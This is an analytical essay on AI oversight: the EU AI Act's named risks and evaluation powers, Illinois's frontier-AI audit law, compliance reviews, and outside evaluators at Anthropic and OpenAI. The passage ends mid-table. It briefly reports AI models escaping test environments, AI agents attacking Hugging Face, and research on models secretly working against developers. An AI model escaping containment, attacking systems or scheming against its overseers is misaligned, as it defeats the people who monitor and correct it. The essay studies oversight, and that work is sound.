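| Named risk | Questions counted | Share of all questions | Largest component | Questions on the most direct capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | Hallucination: 104,640 | Manipulating or deceiving: 642 |
| CBRN | 3,396 | 1.7% | Tendency to use capabilities harmfully: 1,857 | CBRN capabilities: 17 |
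| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | Lawlessness: 1,353 | Offensive cyber: 31 |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | Misalignment: 813 | Evading oversight: 0 |

The researchers counted 171,846 questions under manipulation, but only 642, about 0.3 per cent of the total, directly tested the ability to manipulate, persuade or deceive. Nearly all of the 171,846 concern hallucination or discriminatory bias. Many of the hallucination questions come from an exam-style benchmark that counts any wrong answer to a factual question as a hallucination, although getting a date wrong, for example, is not manipulation. The loss-of-control figure has a similar problem. Of its 844 questions, 813 concern misalignment, and most of those test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams.

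So the 88.2 per cent is close to meaningless, and the true coverage of all four risks in these benchmarks was very thin.

The low figures also need some caution. Prandi and colleagues left SecureBio's tests out of the six benchmarks, although they list them among those OpenAI and Anthropic use and the tests bear directly on one of the named risks. They also acknowledge that companies commission confidential evaluations from organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. The study therefore measures popular public benchmarks, and a company may have tested far more than those contain. The researchers assigned capabilities to risks themselves, since the Code doesn't, and adding up the categories counts some questions twice. Their taxonomy has 13 capabilities and 9 propensities, one fewer of each than the final Code.

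The study can't show what the Code caused, because it appeared in August 2025, a month after the Code, and every benchmark it covers already existed. Developers had built these tests to compare models' knowledge and reasoning, or to catch failures that users had already noticed. If companies now follow the Code's list, they will have to test for risks that the popular benchmarks barely cover. The list would widen testing compared with those benchmarks, but it might confine a specialist evaluator to four subjects when she used to choose her own.

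Finding out whether the list has changed anything would require comparing the tests that companies ran before and after they signed, separately for named and unnamed risks. The AI Office is in the best position to do this because companies that sign must send it a report on each model, while the public gets at most a summary. Each report must include all the evaluation results relevant to systemic risk and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

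### The tests the Commission is paying for

The Commission has ordered tests of its own, which closely follow the list. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* described a €9.08 million tender, in six lots, for outside help in assessing the risks of general-purpose models. Four lots cover the listed risks of CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Another covers "sociotechnical risks", which are not on the list, and the remaining lot isn't devoted to a particular risk.

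Under the European Commission's tender notice, *ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE ACT*, contractors for the five risk lots have much the same tasks. They hold workshops with the AI Office to produce risk models, scenarios and thresholds, and then develop evaluation tools that stay private to the Commission. Keeping the tools private has an advantage over a published metric like New York's, since a company can't train its model on questions it has never seen. The subjects are nevertheless fixed before the work starts, so a contractor on the cyber lot, for example, is hired to build cyber tests.

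A consortium led by FAR.AI, a research organisation, won the CBRN lot. It has promised the AI Office threat models, benchmarks and assessments of frontier models, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*. SecureBio (2026) announced that it would develop the consortium's biological tests and that it already had a similar contract with the US government. The Technopolis Group, a consultancy, describes its own part in the sociotechnical lot in *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office*.

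The funding may influence the field more than the Code does. Few organisations evaluate AI, and several of them now have contracts to improve their testing for the named risks. As a result, companies looking for an outside evaluator under Appendix 3.5 will find experts on pathogens more easily. The sociotechnical lot offsets this a little.

The Commission's public description of the duties has a slightly different fifth item. When enforcement began, the Commission told companies to address the four named risks and "threats to fundamental rights", according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Fundamental rights are one of the five broad types from which companies must draw candidate risks. A company that considered only the four named risks would therefore ignore both the Code's procedure and the Commission's summary of it.

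### The Commission's power to evaluate models

Article 92 of the AI Act lets the AI Office itself evaluate a model on either of two grounds, so the Commission doesn't have to rely on evaluators chosen by the companies.

The AI Office may evaluate a model to assess whether a company is complying with the Act, if the documents and answers it has requested are insufficient. That would normally be a compliance review. The Office may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level. It doesn't need to suspect that the company has broken a rule, and the risk can be one that the Code doesn't name, so this second ground allows a much more open-ended evaluation. The Act's definition of systemic risk still applies, however, and the Office might have to argue about whether a harm is specific to the most capable models before it could investigate.

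A warning from scientists can start such an investigation. Under Article 90, a scientific panel of independent experts may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk rules. The panel has to give its reasons and the relevant facts, so it can't use an alert to request an open-ended investigation. But it doesn't work for the companies and can raise a danger that their assessments all omit, which makes it a useful remedy for an incomplete list.

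The Office can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. It can demand access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. A company that obstructs an evaluation risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

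More detailed rules took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires the Commission to specify the technical means, components and conditions of the access it wants. This protects companies from vague demands, but it also requires evaluators to know roughly what they need before they have seen the model, which suits planned tests better than exploratory ones.

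The Commission also has to check that its experts are independent. According to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, the draft rules had it consider the experts' contractual relationships, among other things. That could be awkward in a field this small. SecureBio, for instance, has tested an OpenAI model by agreement with the company and is now developing tests for the Commission.

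### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and began by sending out questions. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests for information, as Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported on 26 August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates the requests to 24 August. (Mondaq gives 29 August, which can't be right if the press was already reporting them on the 26th.)

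Many of the questions concerned copyright and training data. The Office also asked companies whose models pose systemic risk about safety, including what access they had offered to external evaluators and how they had responded to the results, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*, which relayed a report by the news outlet Euractiv. It also asked how they protected their models from theft. These questions are mostly about procedure. The answers would show whether a company had brought in an outside evaluator, but they might contain little about what the evaluator was free to examine.

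Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described the requests in Lisbon in November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). She said the AI Act requires the use of external experts to test very capable models. That goes further than the voluntary Code, which has two exemptions, and than NPR's description of outside evaluation as a recommendation. If the Office enforces her reading, companies that haven't signed the Code will also need outside evaluators.

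Virkkunen also disclosed that the Office had just sent OpenAI and Anthropic a second set of questions, asking how many times their models had escaped from test environments, which models were involved and which incidents had occurred in Europe. She said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The escapes fall under two of the named risks, loss of control and cyber offence, but naming those risks did not prevent the incidents or give the Commission a full account of them.

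No evaluation under Article 92 had become public by early December 2026. Virkkunen said that requests for information always come first and that the Commission could then open investigations. Etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German technology site Heise, reports that the Commission is building secure environments to test the most advanced models itself and is in contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. The Office has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

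The AI Office may well have too few staff. It employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The Code's chairs had backed a safety unit of 100 and a total of 200 for implementing the Act. A short-staffed office will probably focus on the risks for which it already has contractors, tools and thresholds, even though Article 92 allows it to examine others.

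The AI Office has also sought experts' views on embedded evaluations through the European Commission's *Call for participants* for a workshop, and Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams in frontier laboratories. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, agrees that access is necessary but argues that companies still decide for themselves much of what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody compels them to disclose these as decisions.

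## Audits against a company's own documents

The EU's Code names four risks that every company signing it must assess, but Illinois, California and New York let each company set nearly all of the standard itself. Each state's law requires large developers of frontier models to publish and follow a safety framework, which explains how the company assesses and limits severe risks from its models. Illinois also requires an outside auditor to check every year whether the developer followed its framework.

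Suppose one developer promises to withhold any model that gives a novice useful help with a biological weapon, while another promises to consider biological risk when deciding whether to release a model. Both can keep their promises and get clean audit reports, even if the second releases a model that the first would have withheld.

When companies write their own rules, auditors have few outside standards to apply. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), existing regulations generally require companies to have some kind of safety and security policy, though it may not have to be detailed. There is still a reasonable case for letting companies write the rules. They understand their models better than legislators do, and conventional regulation struggles to keep pace, as Gallagher concedes in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* while attacking the results.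 She writes for the Midas Project, a campaign group that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies.

### What the Illinois auditor has to check

Lawyers who advise AI companies disagree about what the audit under the Illinois Act covers. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) and *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (Latham & Watkins, 2026) describe an audit of compliance with the Act's obligations. Wilson Sonsini describes an audit of the Act's framework requirements. Crowell & Moring (2026), in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, expect auditors to examine "model risks and mitigations", and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* refers to safety audits of the models. A developer expecting a safety audit of its models would look for people who can test them,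 while one preparing for a compliance audit might hire an accounting firm.

The enacted text mostly settles what the audit covers. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires an audit of "compliance with the requirements of this Section". That means Section 10, which deals with frameworks, public reports on new models, summaries of risk from internal use, and false statements. The same subsection uses "this Act" when describing the documents an auditor may see, so the drafters seem to have chosen the narrower phrase for the audit deliberately. Wilson Sonsini's description is the closest to the text, although Section 10 covers more than the framework.

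| Question | Must the auditor answer it? | Provision |
|---|---|---|
| Does the framework address the ten required subjects? | Yes | Section 10(a) |
| Did the developer follow its framework? | Yes | Section 10(a) |
| Are the framework's limits on risk strict enough? | No | None |
| Did the developer publish and justify changes to the framework? | Yes | Section 10(b) |
| Did it publish the required reports on new models? | Yes | Section 10(c) |
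| Did it send the state summaries of risk from internal use? | Yes | Section 10(e) |
| Did it make false statements about catastrophic risk? | Yes | Section 10(f) |
| Did it report serious incidents within 72 hours? | No | Section 15 |
| Did it protect whistleblowers? | No | Section 20 |

Section 10 contains the audit duty and refers to its own requirements each time it describes the audit, so the audit probably doesn't cover incident reporting directly. A lawyer could argue for a wider audit from Section 17, which allows developers to comply with an equivalent federal law instead, but only if that law requires audits of catastrophic risk assessments and of incident reporting. This suggests that some of the drafters thought the Illinois audit covered incident reporting too. Even on the narrower reading, an auditor may have to examine incident reporting, because the framework must describe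 how the developer identifies and responds to incidents. If a developer promises in its framework to report incidents to the state, the auditor has to check that it did.

The developer has the most freedom in writing the framework itself. Section 10 requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous capabilities, mitigations, the security of unreleased models and the use of outside evaluators. It doesn't specify how dangerous a model must be to cross a threshold, or what the developer must do when one does. If the framework describes how the developer reviews whether its mitigations are adequate, the auditor checks that the review took place but doesn't have to repeat it.

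The Act also limits the audit's subject to catastrophic risk, which means a material contribution to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that a model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. Harm to the mental health of many separate users would not qualify. A company that put a promise about mental health in its framework could still argue that the audit didn't cover the promise, because the Act defines a framework as protocols for catastrophic risks.

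The ban on false statements could require the auditor to examine the models' safety in the most depth. If a developer announces that its new model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, an auditor checking that statement may need to see the test results and ask a biologist what they mean. She might be able to stop earlier, because the ban exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. But to judge whether the statement was reasonable, she still has to look at the evidence behind it.

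### The auditor's judgment, access and report

The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", a phrase the Act doesn't define. If a developer promised to test ten models and tested nine, the auditor must decide whether the omission matters. It probably would if the untested model was the developer's flagship, and might not if it was a slightly cheaper version of a model already tested. The auditor must also describe and explain material deviations and give any recommendations for improving compliance, but the Act doesn't require her to recommend a better framework.

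She must also produce a "detailed assessment" of internal controls, including whether the company has given senior staff the authority to carry out its safety policies. This part of the mandate gives her the most discretion. Latham & Watkins expect auditors to consider whether the people in charge have enough authority and resources, and suggest that companies prepare by documenting board oversight and procedures for escalating incidents. An auditor could discover that the head of safety has formal power to delay a release but that nobody consults him, which would be useful to know even if the framework was weak.

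Audits have to follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices. Such standards exist for company accounts, but Krywko found none for AI. The Act also doesn't specify whether the auditor must give reasonable or limited assurance, so two auditors could do very different amounts of work on similar frameworks.

Developers must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for her work, including unredacted versions of anything they publish under the Act. They can make her read documents on their premises and forbid her to take notes or make copies. The Act mentions neither interviews with staff nor direct access to a model, though its list of materials is open-ended. Because the auditor's right to see materials depends on the purpose of the audit, a framework that commits the developer to little also weakens her claim to evidence. For example, she would find it hard to demand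 a developer's tests of how persuasive its model is if neither the framework nor any public statement mentioned persuasion.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor also needs experience employing or contracting with experts on frontier model safety, which an accounting firm could presumably gain by hiring a subcontractor.

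Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It may remove trade secrets and material that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. The officials can ask to see the report, but only subject to the same redactions. (Another provision exempts unredacted reports in the officials' possession from freedom-of-information requests, so the drafters evidently expected that they might sometimes get one.)

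The law firm Cooley warns that audit reports could become roadmaps for regulators by exposing unresolved risks and gaps between policy and practice, and it advises companies to review the role of legal privilege. This is ordinary legal advice, but it gives a company a reason to keep an auditor from going far beyond the questions the statute requires.

The duty to have a framework begins on 1 January 2028. The duty to hire an auditor begins on that date or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Legislators had originally planned to start in 2027. They also clarified what the audit should include after Anthropic, the state's emergency agency and others raised concerns, according to The X Radio. An auditor who started work in January 2028 would have almost no record of compliance under the Act to examine, so the first informative reports may not appear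 until 2029.

A developer that breaks its own framework risks a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, but it faces no penalty for failing to do something it never promised. It can also change the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The auditor can check that the company published a justification, but the Act gives her no standard for rejecting a poor one.

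### Vague and precise promises

The 2025 version of Anthropic's safety framework stated that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before its final decisions on a model's capabilities and safeguards. An auditor could ask whether Anthropic consulted outside experts, but the answer wouldn't affect compliance, because "may" lets the company consult nobody.

In August 2025, xAI adopted a rule that, according to Gallagher, barred the company from deploying a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a benchmark for honesty. An auditor would check each deployed model's score against that threshold. A week after publishing the rule, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent. The company argued that the threshold did not apply because the model was for coding. An auditor would have had to check whether the framework contained that exemption and,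 if it did not, report a deviation.

A precise promise therefore makes a breach much easier to prove. It also lets an auditor stop at a single number, without asking whether MASK is a good measure of how a model behaves with real users or whether 50 per cent is a sensible limit. But a company that knows the limit can aim to score just under it. xAI's later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49 per cent. This shows how small the difference can be between a compliant model and a prohibited one, though it doesn't prove that xAI tuned the model to pass.

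Many promises fall between these two, and they have already caused disputes. OpenAI classified its GPT-5.3-Codex model as "High" in cybersecurity, and critics said this should have triggered safeguards against misaligned behaviour under the company's framework. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only to models that could also act autonomously over long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to evaluate. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that the wording was not ambiguous.

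Google's framework requires new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 the company updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode for its Gemini models. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that its existing evaluations applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. It later said it had done additional evaluations. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think was already running on the new model that Google released a week later.

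A compliance review can uncover things that outsiders can't, even when the framework is flawed. An auditor with access to Google's records could find out which model was running and what evaluations the company had done. In the OpenAI case, she could at least give an independent reading of the disputed passage. Gallagher points out that no independent body currently resolves such disputes before a model's release. An annual audit wouldn't do that either, but the company would no longer have the last word.

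### What compliance reviews can and can't find

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of how such reviews might work. It distinguishes them from adequacy reviews, which consider whether the framework and its implementation are good enough for the risks. It mainly covers voluntary reviews, which Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 had by then promised to commission, though Homewood and colleagues think their analysis may also apply to compulsory ones.

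Outside reviews may improve a company's compliance with its own documents. Research in other fields has found that employees tend to perform better when they anticipate an audit, and staff may tell an outside reviewer about problems they have kept from senior managers. But employees may also hide problems from the reviewer for fear of retaliation, out of loyalty to colleagues, or because disclosure could create legal liability.

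What a reviewer can find depends heavily on the evidence she can use. Suppose a framework promises that staff will escalate serious incidents to senior management. An organisation chart would show who is responsible, and an internal procedure would set out what that person should do. To learn whether staff do escalate incidents, she would have to interview them or trace a past incident from start to finish. System logs might show incidents that nobody escalated. Homewood and colleagues describe a "minimalist" review that relies on evidence such as organisation charts, board minutes and public statements. They acknowledge that reviewers limited to these sources may miss gaps in compliance, but consider such a review feasible as a company's first.

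Someone also has to turn broad promises into checks. The researchers give the example of a company that wants its safety case, its argument that a model is safe enough, to remain accurate after release. They list five controls that would support this, including two designated monitors, a quarterly review of threats and a meeting after each release. A reviewer tests a sample of the controls and records whether the company has implemented each one. All five could be in place while the safety case was out of date, for instance if the quarterly review had missed a new kind of attack. The company, or a firm it has hired, designs these controls before the review. It can therefore set the criteria both when it writes the framework and when it decides what would count as following it.

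Homewood and colleagues warn that subjective commitments may set "a low bar", and that reviews of very vague ones may become "mere box-ticking exercises". Their argument makes it plausible that reviews will drive companies to weaken their frameworks, though they don't claim this themselves. If two companies behave identically, the one with the vaguer framework is less likely to receive a report of non-compliance. Where a breach also carries a penalty, as in Illinois, a company's lawyers have another reason to replace "will" with "may" in its framework.

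Several things could counteract this incentive. Customers and regulators can read the frameworks as well as the audit reports, and some companies want a reputation for being strict. Homewood and colleagues also suggest that reviewers identify every commitment too vague to assess, so that the vagueness is reported as a finding. An Illinois auditor could probably do the same when she describes her methodology, though she isn't required to. Homewood and colleagues would also like companies to replace optional clauses with "if-then" commitments, which state what the company will do if a specified condition arises.

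There is some evidence that frameworks have become weaker, but not that audits caused this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from established risk management and found revisions that weakened commitments or made them less specific without explanation. Several companies measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards. The study also notes that a company with fewer public commitments may have stronger internal processes. Few outsiders had checked compliance when these changes occurred, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such external assessments as limited so far.

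### Facebook's privacy assessments

American regulators used the same two-step structure for privacy long before Illinois applied it to AI. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled charges that Facebook had deceived its users about privacy. The order required Facebook to maintain a comprehensive privacy programme and to have an independent assessor review it every two years for twenty years. The assessor had to certify that its controls were effective enough to give reasonable assurance that users' information was private. Facebook designed the controls, and the accounting firm PwC assessed them.

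PwC measured the programme against a description that Facebook's management had supplied in a written assertion. It concluded that the controls had worked effectively in the two years to February 2017. But in December 2015 Facebook had learned that an app developer had passed users' data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The transfer may have affected up to 87 million people. The published version of PwC's report, which is heavily redacted, doesn't flag the transfer.

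In *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018), Megan Gray, a privacy lawyer and fellow at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, argued that the public mistook these assessments for audits, although an assessor could base its conclusions largely on what the company's management asserted. PwC could satisfy the terms by testing the controls that Facebook had described, although it was allowed to look further.

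In 2019 the FTC imposed a $5 billion penalty on Facebook and changed the terms of its privacy assessments. The assessor must now gather facts, sample and test independently, and cannot rely primarily on management's assertions. The FTC can approve or remove the assessor, and Facebook must notify both the FTC and the assessor of incidents that compromise the data of 500 or more users. In 2023 the FTC reported that an assessor working under these terms had found several gaps and weaknesses in Facebook's privacy programme. The new terms may explain why this assessment was more critical than earlier ones, but the assessor and the political climate had also changed.

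Illinois has adopted only some of these changes. Auditors there must assess internal controls in detail and follow auditing standards, which would normally require evidence beyond management's assertions. But the Act doesn't explicitly limit reliance on those assertions, no state agency approves the auditor, and the auditor doesn't automatically receive incident reports. The comparison with privacy is limited because a privacy assessor can check fairly directly whether an app can still obtain data it shouldn't, while an AI auditor may have no agreed test of a dangerous capability.

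### Disinformation promises that platforms withdrew

The EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers count companies' promises before and after those promises became subject to audit. Article 37 requires the largest online platforms and search engines to undergo an independent audit every year. The auditor examines compliance with the Act's duties and with any commitments the company has made under a code of conduct. The first reports, published in late 2024, covered the statutory duties but not promises about disinformation, which were still in a separate voluntary code.

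That code dated from 2018, and the companies had expanded it in 2022. By January 2025 it had 40 signatories, including platforms, advertising companies and fact-checkers, according to Democracy Reporting International's *Big tech is backing out of commitments countering disinformation*. The European Commission was preparing to recognise it under the Digital Services Act. In February, *Online platforms disinformation code going formal, but X is out* (Kroet, 2025) reported that all major platforms except X would take part. The recognition took effect on 1 July 2025, after which auditors could check the promises.

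The European Audiovisual Observatory (2025) explains that the recognised code has 43 commitments, but an auditor examines only those the company has undertaken, and a signatory may withdraw from the code altogether. On 22 January 2025 the Commission published the platforms' new lists of commitments, which Democracy Reporting International's *Analysis of CoP Commitments* (2025) compared with the lists from 2022. The totals in that analysis are far larger than 43, presumably because the organisation counted each service's undertakings separately.

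| Section of the code | 2022 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 73 | 26 | −64% |
| Political advertising | 105 | 47 | −55% |
| Support for researchers | 82 | 39 | −52% |
| Advertising | 73 | 45 | −38% |
| Empowering users | 110 | 74 | −33% |
| Monitoring of the code | 145 | 111 | −23% |
| Integrity of services | 47 | 42 | −11% |
| Transparency centre | 154 | 139 | −10% |
| Permanent task force | 66 | 63 | −5% |
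| Total | 855 | 586 | −31% |

The number of commitments fell by 31 per cent overall, but by more in the sections on disinformation itself. The three sections on running the code, which cover monitoring, the transparency centre and the task force, lost 52 of 365 commitments, or 14 per cent. The other six lost 217 of 490, or 44 per cent. An auditor can still check whether a platform attends meetings and files reports, but has far fewer promises to check about what the platform provides to users and researchers.

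Democracy Reporting International reported that YouTube, Google Search, Google Ads, LinkedIn and Bing dropped every commitment to cooperate with fact-checkers. It reported separately that all the platforms abandoned the commitment on researchers' access to data. Agence Europe's *Major platforms scale back their fact-checking commitments* lists Google, YouTube and LinkedIn among the services withdrawing from the fact-checking section. Google had told the Commission that month that building fact-checks into its services was neither appropriate nor effective.

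The prospect of an audit may have caused the withdrawals. The platforms revised their lists when they knew that the code was about to gain legal weight, and a company that had no intention of cooperating with fact-checkers had little reason to cancel its promise while nobody could enforce it. *The Moment of Truth for the Code of Conduct on Disinformation* (2025), an analysis by the European Fact-Checking Standards Network, supports this reading. It found that some of the platforms now formally abandoning commitments had ignored them for years. If platforms were already ignoring some commitments, withdrawing them changed less for users than the table suggests.

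Other explanations fit too. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, so American politics may have mattered more than European auditors. Some platforms may also have considered the promise on researchers' access to data redundant, because the Digital Services Act has its own rules on this. A comparison with signatories too small to need an Article 37 audit would help. If they kept their promises while the large platforms withdrew, the audit would seem the more likely cause.

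Auditors can still examine how the platforms handle disinformation, because they must audit the platforms' statutory duties to assess and reduce systemic risks. But an auditor who could once have checked whether YouTube had kept a specific promise to fact-checkers must now judge whether its overall response to a broad risk was sufficient. That judgment is wider and easier for a company to dispute. AI developers in Illinois can't withdraw so completely, because their frameworks must address all ten subjects, though they can promise less on each.

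### Anthropic rewrites its safety policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to contain some of the industry's strictest promises. If a model reached a specified level of dangerous capability, the company had to put required safeguards in place or pause. Under version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, Anthropic no longer committed to pausing if it couldn't meet the required safeguards.

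According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, Anthropic gave two main reasons. It argued that catastrophic risk depends on what all frontier developers do, and that if it slowed down alone, less responsible companies could take the lead and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. Gallagher reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

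The other reason is that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a high threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. According to Gallagher, Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky added that he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments as a result.

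Karnofsky advocated the change, so he had a reason to emphasise the old policy's faults, and no outsider has shown that the pressure altered a particular finding. But a company seldom volunteers that its safety rules rewarded it for underestimating danger. The pressure he describes could also affect findings without anyone lying. When a test gives an uncertain result, a team that knows a positive finding could halt the company's main product may ask for one more experiment, or require stronger evidence of danger than of safety. An auditor checking compliance would then find that Anthropic had applied the right safeguards for the capability level it had declared, and would detect the problem only by questioning whether that level was correct.

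Critics accept much of this diagnosis but reject the remedy. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that the company abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed if that would be dangerous. Readers who responded to Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) objected that a company hasn't committed itself to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Karnofsky answered that he had always regarded the original policy as a first version, and that people should expect a new kind of risk management to change a great deal. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists six versions between September 2023 and April 2026 and describes the policy as a living document.

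Karnofsky had earlier suggested that commitments of this kind could include an escape clause, letting a company stop following them if a rival that didn't follow them was close to building more capable models. If Anthropic had invoked such a clause, an auditor could have checked whether it applied by asking what the company knew about its rivals at the time. Once a company has rewritten its policy, an auditor can check its conduct only against the new text.

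The new version may still lead to broader scrutiny because it has a section on external review, which covers how reviewers are selected, what access they have and what their reviews contain. In the discussion of Karnofsky's post, a defender of the policy argued that it would allow outside evaluators to comment publicly on whether a company's safety case was adequate. Homewood and colleagues distinguish this kind of adequacy review from compliance work, so it could cover more than an audit of the old thresholds. However, such a review would depend on a policy that Anthropic describes as voluntary and can revise again.

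Nobody could have fined Anthropic simply for breaking its old policy, so the policy's revision isn't evidence that legal audits cause companies to retreat. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, written to satisfy California's law and published just before it took effect, bears more directly on that question. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with risk tiers but no binding mitigations attached to them. OpenAI similarly published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, designed to match the three states' laws, on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315, according to Crowell & Moring.

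A company has ordinary reasons to keep a legal document separate from a more ambitious internal policy. Lawyers want terms they are sure the company will meet, while safety staff may want goals it could miss. Gallagher also cites the policy analyst Dean Ball, who considers the flexibility of California's law arguably a strength because the technology changes too fast for legislators to define the best standards. But if Anthropic submits its compliance framework in Illinois, the auditor's duty will be to check that document. The auditor could report full compliance without examining whether Anthropic had kept the stricter promises in its voluntary policy, unless the company had made public statements about those promises that fell under the ban on misleading claims.

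## Scope and access negotiated with the evaluated company

A statute will set the Illinois auditor's questions and give her a legal claim to documents, whereas an evaluator invited by an AI company has only the contract she negotiates with that company. OpenAI's dealings with outside evaluators in the autumn of 2026 show how much such contracts can differ from the public promise that preceded them.

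OpenAI promised twice to admit outside evaluators, first in a pledge by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then in the White House accord. Neither promise is binding, so nobody could have forced the company to admit any evaluators, and a company that falls short of such a pledge faces mainly criticism. The contracts OpenAI signed in November bind the evaluators to limits on whom they may talk to and what they may publish. An evaluator who broke those terms could face legal action.

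### The pledge and the accord

On 12 September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Altman described the arrangement as "employee-like access" to internal systems, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. An ordinary employee can read what colleagues write to one another and ask another team what went wrong last week, so an evaluator with the same access could find a problem that nobody had thought to tell her about. But the phrase describes only access, and OpenAI and its evaluators still had to agree on what the evaluators would study, for how long, and how much they could publish.

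The accord followed on 29 September. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, signed it for the company, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The accord is one page long and not legally enforceable, though President Trump called it "morally binding". The signatories promised four layers of control: technical controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive the reports.

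The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's clause on outsiders, who are to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". They therefore examine the company's controls, and because the standard is "as intended", the company can set the criteria. If a company intends its monitoring system to review one in every hundred actions by its agents, an evaluator could confirm that it does so without considering whether that is enough. The clause doesn't include the word "access", which Altman used.

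The accord also doesn't define who counts as an evaluator. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it doesn't explain who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Avani Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in stricter rules about who may provide it. Without these definitions, two developers could fulfil the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. An evaluator might agree to a narrow scope and issue a favourable report, which customers could mistake for an endorsement of the whole system. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the document doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a single way of testing. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so the companies under evaluation may write the missing definitions themselves.

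### OpenAI's four agreements

The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November cover the first phase of its programme with METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and Goodfire analyses the internal workings of models. Mowshowitz thinks the agreements plausibly fulfil OpenAI's commitments under the accord, but notes that the company didn't mention Altman's pledge, which promised more.

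The table lists the terms as Mowshowitz, Boise State Public Radio and Mother Jones describe them. A reinforcement learning run is a stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training.

| Term | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
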